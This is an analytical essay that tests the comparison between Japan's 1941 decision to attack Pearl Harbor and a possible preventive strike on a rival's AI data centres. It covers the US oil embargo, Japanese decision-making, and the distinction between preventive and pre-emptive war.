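# Pearl Harbor and the AI Race: Could Fear of Being Overtaken Lead to an Attack on a Rival's Compute?

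## What the comparison claims, and the terms it uses

The Pearl Harbor comparison in AI policy is between Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 and a hypothetical attack by a government or company on the data centres of a rival that is pulling ahead in artificial intelligence. The comparison is invited by two features of 1941. Japan's leaders expected a war with the United States, and an American oil embargo was weakening Japan while they delayed. Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips, and some strategists expect the first country to reach human-level AI to stay ahead for generations.

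Observers of the US and China have drawn this parallel publicly for some years. Ray Dalio, founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, drew it on television as the US Commerce Department prepared tighter chip rules, saying "Chips is like oil back then" (Fortune, 2023). ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, a podcast interview with the historian Michael Barnhart, identified export controls, financial sanctions and bad intelligence as themes common to both periods. Another ChinaTalk episode, *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*, compared the ring of powers around Japan with the semiconductor controls, and used "temporal claustrophobia" to mean the sense of running out of time that can push a state into war.

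On the morning of Sunday, 7 December 1941, 353 aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked the American Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, and the airfields nearby. They sank five battleships and damaged three, destroyed 188 aircraft and left 2,403 people dead or missing, according to *Pearl Harbor Attack*, the US Navy's account, published by its Naval History and Heritage Command. Japan lost 29 planes. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, Jeffrey Record's 2009 monograph for the US Army War College, describes the raid as a flanking move in support of the main campaign to conquer Malaya, Singapore, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies, where Japan could find its own oil. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the raid, wanted the American fleet out of the way for at least six months.

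### The argument in steps

Laid out so that a reader can check each part, the argument runs like this:

1. Japan's leaders in 1941 thought war with the United States was inevitable.
2. An embargo was eroding their ability to fight it.
3. So they struck while they still could.
4. A government or company in an AI race may come to think that a rival will inevitably overtake it.
5. Controls on chips may be eroding its ability to keep up.
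6. So it too may strike while it can, and the rival's data centres are an obvious target.

Record's history supports the three statements about Japan, though the list simplifies it. Japan could have regained access to oil by withdrawing from China and Indochina, but its leaders preferred a war they doubted they could win. Record attributes that decision to pride as well as the threat of economic ruin, and treats Japanese aggression in East Asia as the root cause of the conflict. A comparison that applies only the embargo to AI omits much of this explanation.

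The two halves of the list also describe different fears. Japan's leaders expected a war, whereas the follower in an AI race expects to lose its place. A country can fall behind for decades without anyone attacking it, so step 4 leads to violence only if the follower also thinks that the winner would use its lead to dominate or disarm everyone else. We can't infer from the events of 1941 whether particular people in Beijing, Washington or a company boardroom believe this.

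The AI half of the argument has support that does not depend on the Japanese case. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers by specialists in AI and international relations. In one of them, Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND argues that the AI race is most likely to lead to war through an attack meant to halt or slow a rival's progress, especially when the rival seems about to win. Mueller mainly has China and the United States in mind, but extends the reasoning in a footnote to AI companies attacking their competitors. The leader might also attack, to protect its advantage. The Pearl Harbor comparison covers only the party that fears decline, so it is narrower than the danger Mueller describes.

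### Compute, and why an attacker would aim at it

Compute means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and the data centres that house and power those chips. A developer is any company or state programme that builds the most capable models. Export controls are government rules that restrict foreign sales of goods such as advanced chips and the machines that make them.

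An AI programme needs much more than chips. According to a Hoover Institution (2026) working paper, the inputs to the race include the plants that make advanced chips, the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, electricity, a few hundred elite engineers, a much larger number of electricians, and capital markets able to finance up to $9 trillion of spending over five years. Much of what a programme needs cannot be bombed, because knowledge spreads between laboratories, money can be moved, and a trained model is a file that its owner can keep in several places.

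Compute is the most exposed physical part of an AI programme. A developer packs chips by the thousand into large buildings that draw enormous amounts of power and can't move. Copies of the model don't make up for losing the chips, since a developer without compute can neither train a successor nor run the existing model for many users. Mueller's list of possible targets therefore includes data centres, chip foundries, and power stations and transmission lines, as well as the models themselves and the people who build them. The possible methods range from long-range missiles to cyberattack, covert sabotage and assassination.

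In 1941 the United States withheld oil and Japan attacked ships, whereas in the AI version compute is both withheld and attacked. Japan's wider campaign aimed to seize oil to replace the supply it had lost. A follower that wrecked a rival's data centre would gain no chips and could hope only to slow the rival down.

### What "winning" would mean

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), defines it in roughly this way. Mueller's definition also requires that the AI be able to improve itself autonomously. This requirement matters to the argument because if each system can build a better one, a country that reaches AGI six months late may keep falling further behind. That country would have more reason to panic than if AGI merely matched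 people and the gap stayed at six months. Self-improvement might eventually lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival. Wildeford, summarising the case for MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, describes it as a position in which even nuclear-armed adversaries could not mount significant resistance. MAIM is a proposal for states to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

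Many analysts doubt that AI could deliver anything like this. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Mueller, argues that AGI will not give anyone a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence against a well-prepared nuclear power. He concludes that a nuclear state can keep refusing demands however rich its rival becomes. CNAS makes the milder point that a state which builds AGI still has to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, and may sometimes fail to do so.

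If Fearon is right, the follower in step 4 has much less to fear than it thinks. That doesn't refute the argument, which depends on what leaders believe. Mueller says that beliefs about how close AGI is, and about what it will do, matter more for stability than the facts. A government that wrongly expects a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage has the same motive to attack as one that expects it correctly.

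### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

Politicians use "pre-emptive" and "preventive" loosely, but how we classify Pearl Harbor depends on the difference. A state makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes the other side is about to strike. It makes a preventive attack when no strike is imminent, to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force with Mueller as its lead author, describes the pre-emptive attacker as wanting to strike first rather than second, and the preventive attacker as wanting to fight sooner rather than later.

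The standard example of each is an Israeli attack. Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt and then Syria was pre-emptive, because it was meant to forestall what Israel took to be a coordinated assault by its neighbours. The 1981 air raid on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear facility, was preventive, because Israel feared what Iraq might be able to do in later years.

RAND reads international law as accepting genuine pre-emption as self-defence, but usually not prevention. Gray (2007), in *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, is more permissive, calling preventive action "legal, or legal enough", but he insists that it is a war of choice and a gamble. A pre-emptive attacker strikes an enemy that has already decided on war, whereas a preventive attacker chooses war based on a guess about the future, which becomes less reliable the more distant the danger is.

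Japan's decision for war in 1941 was preventive. No American attack was imminent, and Roosevelt and the senior military chiefs wanted to avoid a war in the Pacific while they dealt with Germany. But Japan's leaders thought war would come anyway and that their chances were shrinking. In Record's account, preventive war rests on these two assumptions. The raid on Hawaii itself comes close to what RAND calls operational pre-emption, which means hitting enemy forces before they can act in a conflict already under way. Japan's navy was sure that the United States would fight once Japan invaded the British and Dutch colonies, so it wanted to strike first in a war that Tokyo had already chosen.

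An attack on a rival's data centre to keep it from reaching AGI would also be preventive, though the line between preventive and pre-emptive could blur. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the 2025 collection, warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes its rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Its leaders might see being overtaken and being attacked as the same thing. A preventive attack can also seem as urgent as a pre-emptive one when a state faces a closing window of opportunity, a period in which its chances are better than they will be later. Before the attack on Osirak, Israel believed that it had to act at once or lose the chance, even though the threat was years away.

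### The race in December 2026

American companies build the most capable AI models, and the best Chinese developers are some months behind. Their main constraint is chips. Washington imposed export controls on advanced chips in 2022 and tightened them in each of the next three years, although smugglers have brought some of the hardware into China. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, argues that computing power should be the main measure of the two countries' technological competition. It also describes a belief among strategic planners that the first country to reach AGI will found a "hundred-year dynasty". In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) regard an all-out race driven by that belief as a serious security risk for the United States.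 The belief seems to be weaker in China. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the fixed goal it is in Silicon Valley. The two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

### What a historical analogy can prove

Pearl Harbor refutes the claim that a weaker power would never strike a much stronger one over a cut-off supply. Before the attack, Dean Acheson, then an Assistant Secretary of State, held that "no rational Japanese" could expect an attack on the United States to bring anything but disaster. American industry was about ten times the size of Japan's. Acheson was right about the disaster, but he should not have taken comfort from it, because Japan attacked anyway. The case establishes that such an attack is possible, and Record words one of the lessons with about the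 right strength: economic sanctions *can* amount to an act of war.

A well-documented case can also show which conditions the mechanism needed. Japan's leaders expected war, thought their position would worsen with time, and saw no way out that they were willing to accept. They had a fleet that could reach the target and a vague hope that early victories would lead to a tolerable peace. Each of these conditions has a counterpart to look for in AI, and the comparison weakens with each one that is missing.

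The analogy can't be used to estimate how probable an attack is. People remember Pearl Harbor because the attack came, and they don't name analogies after crises in which a government considered striking and then didn't. RAND's study describes how the United States considered preventive war against the Soviet Union and a preventive attack on China during the Cold War, but carried out neither. By its count, the invasion of Grenada in 1983 was the only time in the 60 years before the 2003 Iraq war that the United States used large-scale force to remove a future threat before being attacked. Estimating the probability of an attack would require counting the governments that felt the same pressures as Japan did in 1941 and held back.

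No country had nuclear weapons when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, but China and the United States both have them now. If Fearon is right about what those weapons still rule out, even a good count of wars before 1945 would probably produce a rate that overstates the danger.

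## How sanctions and American shipbuilding put Japan's forces on a deadline

When Japan invaded China in 1937, its fleet ran largely on American oil, and its steelworks depended on American scrap iron. The Roosevelt administration opposed the invasion and, from 1940, cut off these supplies in stages. Meanwhile, Congress ordered a navy that Japan could not match. By the autumn of 1941, Japan's commanders faced two deadlines, since their fuel would run out and the American fleet would become too big to fight.

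### The sanctions before the asset freeze

In July 1939 the United States gave notice that it would leave its 1911 commercial treaty with Japan, and the withdrawal took effect in January 1940. In December 1939 Washington also asked American oil companies to stop giving Japan plans, plants or technical information for making aviation fuel, and Phillips and Universal Oil cancelled contracts, according to the Korean historian Jaeik Ahn (2024), in *From a Japanese Asset Freeze to a De Facto Japanese Embargo*.

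The National Defense Act of July 1940 let the president restrict exports of goods the United States needed for defence. Later that month Roosevelt stopped sales of high-octane aviation fuel, some lubricants, and certain grades of steel and scrap iron. In September he stopped all scrap iron exports, and Japan's steel industry had to draw down its stockpiles and run well below capacity. He added iron ore and steel in December, then copper, brass, bronze, zinc, nickel and potash in January 1941. The United States had supplied 80 percent of the copper Japan needed. After January, according to Record, the list grew almost every week.

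Ordinary oil stayed off the list. In July 1940, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau had proposed stopping oil exports completely and having the British destroy every oil well in the Dutch East Indies. Sumner Welles, the second-ranking official at the State Department, objected that this could drive Japan into war with Britain. So the restriction covered only fuel of 87 octane or more. American military aircraft used 100-octane fuel, and Japan could still buy anything up to 86 octane.

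For a year, Japan responded to the threat of an oil embargo by buying all the fuel it could. Between July 1940 and January 1941 it bought 3.4 million barrels of ordinary petrol, five times the 1939 average. American export officials noticed that it was also buying aviation fuel mixed into ordinary fuel and separating the two at home. The State Department's *The Export of Petroleum Products to Japan* reports that by April 1941 officials had licensed the export of about 9.2 million barrels of petrol to Japan since the restrictions began, more than twice what Japan had normally imported in a year from all countries before the war.

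Ahn describes two American studies from the spring of 1941, one by naval intelligence and one by the export control office. The analysts thought the aviation fuel ban was pointless because Japan could refine its own, and concluded that only a complete oil embargo with allied help would hurt. They estimated that Japan had enough oil for about two years of war, and concluded that it would have no choice but to seize the Dutch East Indies once its imports stopped.

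### How a partial squeeze became a total cut-off

In July 1941 Japan prepared to occupy southern French Indochina, which would put its forces within reach of Malaya, Singapore and the Indies. Roosevelt's cabinet agreed on 18 July to respond by freezing Japanese assets. Harold Ickes, the Interior Secretary, also wanted to end oil sales. Roosevelt refused because he thought Japan would then attack the Indies and spread the war across the Pacific. He preferred to put a noose around Japan's neck and "give it a jerk now and then".

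On 24 July Roosevelt told the Japanese ambassador, Kichisaburo Nomura, that the United States had kept selling Japan oil for two years to avoid giving it an incentive or a pretext to move on the Indies. He also offered to ask the other powers to guarantee Indochina's neutrality, like Switzerland's, if Japan pulled its forces out. Nomura replied that this would be very difficult, partly because Japan would lose face. Welles's *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State* (1941) is the American record of the meeting.

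The asset freeze followed on 26 July. It put all trade and finance involving Japanese interests under government control, as Roosevelt (1941) announced in his *Statement on the Executive Order on Freezing Japanese and Chinese Assets*. It did not ban oil exports, but Japanese importers, who already needed an export licence for oil, now also needed permission to pay for it with frozen dollars. That permission came from a committee of three officials led by Dean Acheson.

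Roosevelt approved a ration of petroleum for Japan. In a letter of 31 July, *The Under Secretary of State (Welles) to President Roosevelt*, Welles proposed letting Japan buy petroleum products up to 1935–36 amounts, provided they were unsuitable for making aviation fuel. Roosevelt returned the letter marked "SW OK. FDR". The next day Welles sent a telegram, *The Acting Secretary of State to Collectors of Customs* (1941), cancelling the export licences that Japanese buyers already held, so they had to apply again.

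Some Japanese buyers did get new export licences but still couldn't pay. The Treasury Department (1941) set out a procedure on 7 August under which officials would refuse oil shipments unless the cargo had an export licence, so a licensed cargo should have been able to sail. But the Treasury had not decided whether Japan could pay from its frozen accounts while it seemed to have other money available in the Americas. Ahn reports that by 16 August, Japanese buyers had applied for $2.1 million of oil and held export licences for $180,000 of it. Acheson's committee would not release the money even for the licensed oil.

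Historians disagree about who intended this. Irvine Anderson blamed a bureaucratic tangle, while Jonathan Utley blamed Acheson, who he thought had acted on his own authority. The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy* follows Utley and describes Acheson dominating the committee while Secretary of State Cordell Hull was on holiday and Roosevelt was at sea meeting Churchill. Ahn rejects both explanations. At the cabinet meeting of 24 July, a Treasury official noted that Roosevelt did not want oil exempted from the freeze and wanted a policy officials could change from day to day without a new order. Five days later Acheson told his committee that Welles wanted it to take no action on Japanese applications for the time being.

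Welles's letter to Roosevelt partly supports Ahn. Welles told the president that the committee was holding applications, so Roosevelt knew about the hold before he left to meet Churchill. But Welles also wrote that the committee would later grant licences in line with the ration. The day before the letter, a State Department economist had drawn up a timetable for stopping trade completely for two weeks, then allowing a limited exchange of Japanese silk for American oil for two months. Most likely, Roosevelt approved a pause and nobody ended it.

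Roosevelt could have ended the cutoff when Nomura complained to him on 28 August that the oil had stopped. He replied that Japan could have oil within its quota, but neither he nor Hull then acted. Record finds Roosevelt's reasons unclear and offers several guesses: a reversal might have looked like a retreat; if Roosevelt now thought war was certain, it made sense to weaken Japan first; and he needed the cabinet's anti-Japanese hardliners to support his policy in Europe.

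The embargo may also have looked safer than it had a year earlier. *Memorandum by Miss Ruth Bacon of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs*, a State Department paper of 31 July, argued that Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union had left Japan open to attack from all sides in a Pacific war, and so less likely to move promptly against the Indies. Japan did not attack in the first two weeks, and on 8 August it proposed a summit between its prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, and Roosevelt. Ahn thinks this persuaded Washington that the pressure was working without provoking war. If so, Washington read too much into two quiet weeks, because Japan had enough oil for many months and could negotiate first and fight later.

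The embargo also depended on Britain and the Netherlands, since Japan could otherwise have bought oil from the Indies. On 4 August, Acheson told Dutch colonial representatives that if they refused to export oil to Japan, the United States would block payment for it. Both governments stopped their sales, though they wanted to know whether America would protect their colonies in return. On 26 and 27 September, the State Department formally told them that the freeze had ended American oil exports to Japan, and asked them to keep withholding their oil too. By then the two-week pause had lasted two months. Record estimates that Japan lost between 50 and 75 percent of its foreign trade overall.

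### How long the oil would last

According to Record, Japan imported about 90 percent of its oil, and 75 to 80 percent of those imports came from the United States. By those figures, America supplied roughly 70 percent of all the oil Japan used. Ahn collects similar estimates for 1938. Edward Miller estimates that Japan imported 85 percent of its oil, and Satoshi Iwama that 71 percent of its oil imports came from America. No other supplier could easily replace the United States, which produced 63 percent of the world's oil in 1940. The Dutch East Indies produced only 3 percent, but that was enough for Japan, and the Indies were near.

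Jeffrey Record estimates that Japan had stockpiled enough oil for 18 to 24 months of normal consumption, and for less time if it began a major campaign. Japanese leaders gave their colleagues very different dates for when the fuel would run out. Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the national planning board, told a conference before the Emperor on 6 September that liquid fuel would run out by June or July 1942, even with strict controls on civilian use. Two months later the new prime minister, Hideki Tojo, said that Japan would have no petroleum for military use in two years, which meant late 1943.

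The two estimates differ by well over a year, most likely because Suzuki and Tojo were counting different things. Suzuki was talking about the whole country's stock, which factories and civilians also drew on. Tojo was talking about how long the armed forces' fuel would last if Japan "just sat tight" and fought no new campaign. A country that reserves fuel for its warships can run short at home long before its fleet does. This explanation is an inference, because neither man gave his arithmetic in the passages that Record quotes. Both were also arguing that delay was dangerous, so neither had reason to overstate how long the fuel would last.

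Japan had less time than even the earlier date suggests. It had to attack well before its fuel was due to run out, while it still had enough for the conquest of the Indies and the months after it. Russett (1972), in *No Clear and Present Danger*, a sceptical history of America's entry into the war, points out that the oilfields might be out of action for many months, and that American ships and aircraft could threaten the tankers on their way home.

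After the embargo, army officers came to see Japan as in danger of running out of resources, according to JACAR, a Japanese archive of historical records. On 12 September the war minister told students to economise because emergency supplies of fuel were limited.

### The fleet that Japan could not match

Besides the need for oil, American shipbuilding gave Japan's admirals a reason to hurry. In July 1940 Congress passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which called for 18 aircraft carriers, 6 battleships, 33 cruisers, 115 destroyers and 43 submarines, and would increase the American navy's tonnage by 70 percent. The ships took years to build, and Japan was in an unusually good position until they arrived.

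In late 1941 the Japanese navy had 70 percent of the American navy's tonnage, including American ships in the Atlantic. In the Pacific alone Japan was ahead, with ten carriers to America's three and ten battleships to its eight. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the United States had wanted to limit Japan to 60 percent of American capital ship tonnage, and Japan had balked at that, as the U.S. Naval Institute recounts.

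Based on the two countries' building programmes, and leaving wartime losses aside, Japanese planners expected their navy's tonnage to fall to 65 percent of America's in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. To stay at 70 percent in 1944, Japan would have needed more than twice the tonnage it expected to have. Hajime Sugiyama, the army chief of staff, correctly warned that the gap in aircraft would widen especially fast. Japan built 3,200 combat aircraft in 1941 and America built 1,400, but in 1944 Japan built 8,300 and America built 37,500.

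This decline would have continued without the embargo. Congress had ordered the ships a year before the asset freeze, and the shipyards would have kept building them even if Roosevelt had restored the oil. He could have done that with a signature, but it is hard to imagine a Japanese concession that would have led Congress to cancel a fleet it also wanted for the Atlantic. The sanctions did make the ratio somewhat worse for Japan, because the scrap iron ban prevented any significant growth in its steel output. But Japan would have lost a building race even with unlimited American scrap, as Admiral Yamamoto, who had seen Detroit's car factories, told his colleagues.

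The projected decline was slow at first, with a drop of five points in 1942, then fifteen, then twenty. If ships had been the only problem, Japan could have waited a year and still had almost two thirds of the American tonnage. But the oil embargo meant that it couldn't wait that long. In his *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference* (1941), Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the conference of 6 September that Japan's oil and other war materials were running down "day by day" and that its power to defend itself was shrinking with them. Based on shipbuilding alone, Japan had a window of opportunity of perhaps two years, but the fuel shortage reduced it to months.

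### Whether the embargo caused the war

Russett argues that Japan would not have attacked without the American, British and Dutch embargo. He sees the advance into Southeast Asia as a sign of weakness. Japan was stuck in China and needed raw materials to keep fighting there, and once it could not buy them, it decided to take them. The navy might have accepted a settlement that gave up the China campaign, but it would not wait while its fuel ran out. The army refused to leave China, and Washington would not sell oil unless Japan withdrew, so conquest was the only way left to get it.

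The order of events in July complicates any simple account of sanctions pushing Japan towards war. On 2 July, more than three weeks before the asset freeze, Japan's leaders met in the Emperor's presence to decide how to respond to Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union. The foreign minister, Yosuke Matsuoka, wanted to join in and attack Siberia, as did Yoshimichi Hara, the president of the Privy Council, who called it "the chance of a lifetime". They lost the argument, partly because Japanese military intelligence doubted that Germany would win quickly. The conference postponed any attack on the Soviet Union and approved plans for bases in southern Indochina, as a step towards control of Southeast Asia. The policy paper it adopted called for preparations for war with Britain and the United States, and declared that the possibility of such a war would not deter Japan.

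The United States had broken Japan's main diplomatic code and soon learned of the decision. By 10 July Welles was discussing a response with the British ambassador, and by 18 July the cabinet had agreed on the asset freeze. So the freeze was a response to the southward advance and can't have caused it. Russett describes the conference as a decision to press on despite a high risk of war with America.

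Still, the leaders who met on 2 July decided only to move into Indochina and accept the risk, not to invade the Indies or attack Hawaii. Until around that time Japanese planners had hoped to get Dutch oil peacefully, according to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy*, a Japanese monograph on pre-war planning, and in March 1941 the naval staff had only an extremely rough study of a war with America and Britain. Yamamoto had begun planning a raid on Pearl Harbor early in the year, but navies plan for many wars that never happen. The leaders were already under economic pressure when they chose the southward advance. They had lost American scrap iron and copper, and Record thinks they had good reason to fear that oil would be next.

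Other historians emphasize Japan's long-standing aims. Ian Kershaw, whom Record quotes, holds that no faction of the Japanese elite could give up the goals of victory in China and dominance of the Far East. Basil Rauch went further in a 1950 book that Russett attacks, arguing that by 1941 Japan would accept no agreement that gave it less than everything it might win by force. Ahn is closer to Kershaw, holding that Japan and the United States had incompatible plans for East Asia that diplomacy could not reconcile.

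Record falls somewhere between the camps, and his position is not entirely consistent. He calls war probably inevitable by the end of 1941, given Japan's ambitions and its alliance with Hitler. Elsewhere he writes that war might well have been avoided if Washington had accepted some Japanese control in Manchuria and north China and had understood what its sanctions would provoke. These claims are hard to reconcile unless he means that war was inevitable given that neither side would yield on China.

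Russett's "but for" argument has the same problem. It treats Japan's refusal to leave China as a fixed fact and the embargo as a choice, when both were choices. Without the embargo there may well have been no attack in December 1941, but it is just as true that there would have been no asset freeze that July if Japan had stayed out of southern Indochina. Russett's case is much stronger on timing. For two years Japan had American oil and did not invade the Indies, but within weeks of losing it, the navy was demanding a settlement or a war. American analysts had predicted that spring that Japan would respond to a complete cut-off by seizing the Indies, and Roosevelt had been saying much the same since 1940, so historians were not the first to see the pattern.

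The embargo explains why Japan went to war in 1941 rather than later, and it probably persuaded leaders who might have waited. It does not explain why they wanted Southeast Asia or had troops in Indochina. If the oil had kept flowing, they would still have watched the American fleet grow too large for them to fight, and we cannot tell from the records whether they would have attacked in 1942 or let the chance pass. Ahn believes that Roosevelt tacitly approved the cut-off but warns against claiming that he used it to lure Japan into attacking. Welles told a British colleague on 9 August that a clash looked unavoidable if Japan kept to its policy of conquest, and that it was sensible to keep the talks going and put the war off until America was readier.

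## How Japan's leaders came to believe war was inevitable

The fuel deadlines that Nagano and Suzuki described pushed Japan toward war because most of its leaders expected to fight the United States eventually and wanted to do it while their ships could still move. By the autumn of 1941 few of them questioned that expectation, but several doubted that Japan could win, and the leaders argued for three months before acting.

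### Who decided

Eight men made most of the decisions: the prime minister, the foreign, war and navy ministers, and the chiefs and vice chiefs of the army and navy staffs. They met, sometimes with other ministers, as the Liaison Conference. Record counts 56 of its meetings on the question of war between 18 April and 4 December 1941. Six of the eight were serving officers, and the number rose to seven in October when General Hideki Tojo, the war minister, became prime minister.

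The Liaison Conference sent its major decisions to an Imperial Conference, where Emperor Hirohito approved them as a formality. Hirohito almost always sat in silence, and Yoshimichi Hara, the president of the Privy Council, spoke for him. According to Record, the Emperor opposed war with the United States and delayed it by six weeks before giving way to the military. The prime minister had little more power, because the constitution did not let him dismiss ministers. A single minister could bring down the government by refusing either to agree or to resign.

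### The deadline of 6 September

The Imperial Conference of 6 September set a time limit for diplomacy. According to JACAR's *The 6th Imperial Conference*, Japan would finish preparing for war by the end of October while it kept negotiating, and would go to war at once if the talks had not produced what it wanted by early October. The wording is slightly weaker in the Tokyo war crimes tribunal's translation, *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*, which says that Japan would at that point "forthwith decide upon war". The weaker wording fits what happened, since the leaders missed the deadline and debated the whole matter again.

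Japan's minimum demands, which *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War* prints in full, were steep. Britain and the United States were to stop helping China's Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, stop strengthening their bases in the Far East, and restore trade. In return, Japan would promise not to use Indochina as a base for attacking any neighbour except China, to leave Indochina once there was a fair peace, and to respect the neutrality of the Philippines.

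The army and navy ministries had prepared questions and answers for the Emperor to go with the policy. In them, they called Japanese and American aims incompatible and wrote that it was "historically inevitable" that the conflict would end in war. They also argued that giving up part of Japan's programme for a temporary peace would be useless, because the United States would use the time to arm and then demand more, until Japan lay prostrate at its feet.

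The argument about concessions did more damage than the one about history. A government that thinks war is likely can still try to prevent it by making concessions. But if every concession leads to another demand, compromise only delays the war until a worse time. No American promise could have disproved this, because Japan's leaders feared what the United States would do once it was stronger.

Hirohito broke his usual silence at this conference to read a poem by his grandfather, the Emperor Meiji, which asked why the winds and waves raged when all the seas were brothers. His ministers and commanders understood that they had to show they had exhausted diplomacy before going to war. Soon afterwards, on 24 September, the two chiefs of staff, Sugiyama and Nagano, demanded in writing that the government decide by 15 October. They wanted most of the southern campaign over by mid-March, in case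 the Soviet Union attacked in the north, so it had to begin by mid-November. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy* argues that their insistence on this date pushed Japan to the point where a large war was inevitable.

On 12 October, Prime Minister Konoe invited the key ministers to his home, where he and his foreign minister suggested withdrawing troops from China and Tojo strongly opposed them, according to JACAR. The navy minister would not take a side. Two days later, Konoe urged Tojo to "give in for a time" and save Japan from war with America. Tojo refused because he thought a withdrawal would endanger Japan's hold on Manchuria and then Korea. Konoe resigned, and on 18 October Tojo became prime minister, with an order from the Emperor to reconsider everything regardless of the September conference's decisions.

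### The review that ended in war

The new government took the order seriously. From 23 October until late into the night of 1 November, the Liaison Conference debated whether to seize the Indies, bargain for oil, or do neither and endure the hardship. Shigenori Togo, the new foreign minister, and Okinori Kaya, the finance minister, opposed war. The navy minister and Suzuki also leaned against it at first.

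The written results, *Conclusions Reached After Study of "The Outline for the Execution of the Empire's National Policy"*, are more cautious than the decision they led to. The navy was confident about the opening campaign but reported that no military action could force the United States to submit. The conference expected little help from Germany. The study favoured waiting until March 1942 on diplomatic grounds, because the Soviet Union was expected to be weaker in the east by then and Britain busier elsewhere. The military staffs answered that an offensive would be impossible by March, since the Philippines and Malaya were receiving about 4,000 more soldiers a month and building eleven new air bases. The conference accepted this argument and settled on early December at the latest.

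On 1 November Nagano argued with Togo and Kaya about whether to fight at all. He could not promise that Japan would win, and he would not say how the war would be going in its third year, but he kept repeating that it was better to fight now than later. The navy minister and Suzuki changed sides during the review. A forecast that Japan would build more ships and lose fewer after the second year had persuaded them that the country could survive a long war. The forecast was badly wrong, and by the end of the second year Japan was losing ships faster than it could build them. Togo and Kaya eventually consented too.

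The Imperial Conference of 5 November approved going to war in early December unless diplomacy succeeded by the start of 1 December. Togo had two last offers to make. Under Plan A, most Japanese troops would leave China within two years of a peace treaty, but garrisons would stay in parts of the north, in Mongolia and on Hainan island for a period that officials informally put at about 25 years. Plan B did not address the troops in China. Japan would advance no further in Southeast Asia, and might pull back from southern Indochina, if the United States restored trade, supplied oil and stopped hindering Japan's efforts to settle the war in China. Record thinks the conference made war truly inevitable because Washington could not possibly have accepted Japan's terms.

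Secretary of State Hull replied on 26 November by demanding a complete withdrawal from China and Indochina. The fleet that would attack Hawaii was already at sea when the Liaison Conference met the next day. In *Testimony by Prime Minister Tojo before the International Military Tribunal*, Tojo recalled that everyone at the conference was "dumbfounded" by the severity of Hull's demand.

On 29 November the government explained its position to the former prime ministers, and two of them, Admirals Yonai and Okada, advised against war even if the talks failed. Konoe asked why Japan could not carry on without trade and without fighting. Tojo replied that this would end in "gradual impoverishment", according to *The Decision for War*, a chapter of the US Army's official history. Tojo testified that he had no definite plan to offer for ending the war. The Liaison Conference had considered asking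 the Soviet Union or the Vatican to mediate but had little confidence in the idea, and Tojo invited suggestions. The next day the Emperor heard from his brother, Prince Takamatsu, that the navy wanted to avoid war, and sent for Tojo. Tojo said that everyone wanted to avoid war, and advised the Emperor to ask the navy's leaders if he had any doubt.

At the last Imperial Conference, on 1 December, Hara asked whether "China" in the American demands included Manchuria, which Japan had held for ten years. Togo was not sure. He replied that the Americans had recognised Manchuria in April and that nobody had discussed it since, but he believed it was included. The record does not show that anyone proposed asking Washington. Hara consented because he saw no alternative, and the Emperor said nothing.

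### What held the belief up

Most of the leaders assumed that a war with Britain would also be a war with the United States. At first the navy used this assumption to argue for caution. In 1940 the army staff was willing to fight Britain and hoped that America would stay out. The navy replied that America would certainly come in, so Japan should use force only if its survival was at stake. After the asset freeze the leaders thought it was, and the assumption that America would join the war became a reason to attack America too.

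Washington had never said that it would fight for British or Dutch colonies. Russett shows that the Japanese inferred that it would from American weapons shipments to the British and Dutch, a chain of new airfields leading to the Philippines, staff talks in Singapore, and the three governments freezing Japanese assets on the same day. Tojo even cited Pan American's permission to open an air route between Singapore and Manila. Roosevelt and Hull were willing to let Tokyo believe there was a joint defence plan, presumably because they thought it would deter Japan.

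The two services also had reasons to keep quiet about their weaknesses. The army had no plan for a war with the United States and had never seriously assessed it as an enemy. It considered such a war the navy's business, and saw no need to worry unless the navy stated flatly that it could not win. The navy never did. It had spent some thirty years stressing the danger from America while the army stressed the danger from Russia, so it would have been awkward, to say the least, for the admirals to announce that they could not fight the enemy they had been preparing for. (This is an inference about motive, but it fits the navy minister's silence in October and the message that reached the Emperor through his brother.)

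The army could not admit failure in China, where 180,000 of its soldiers had died. Russett points out that the army's political influence at home also depended on the campaign. Tojo feared that a concession might set off a revolt by extremist officers, and nationalists had assassinated several conciliatory politicians in the 1930s. Leaders could therefore lose their power or their lives by agreeing to a settlement that would do Japan as a whole little harm.

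Admiral Yamamoto was much franker, but he commanded the fleet and did not sit in the conferences. In October 1940 he predicted that Tokyo would burn to the ground three times. A year later, about two months before the attack, he wrote that Japan "must not start a war with so little chance of success". He also insisted on the raid. Record recounts in a later article for HistoryNet that the original plans included an invasion of the Philippines but no attack on Hawaii. Yamamoto argued that leaving the Pacific Fleet beside the route south was too dangerous.

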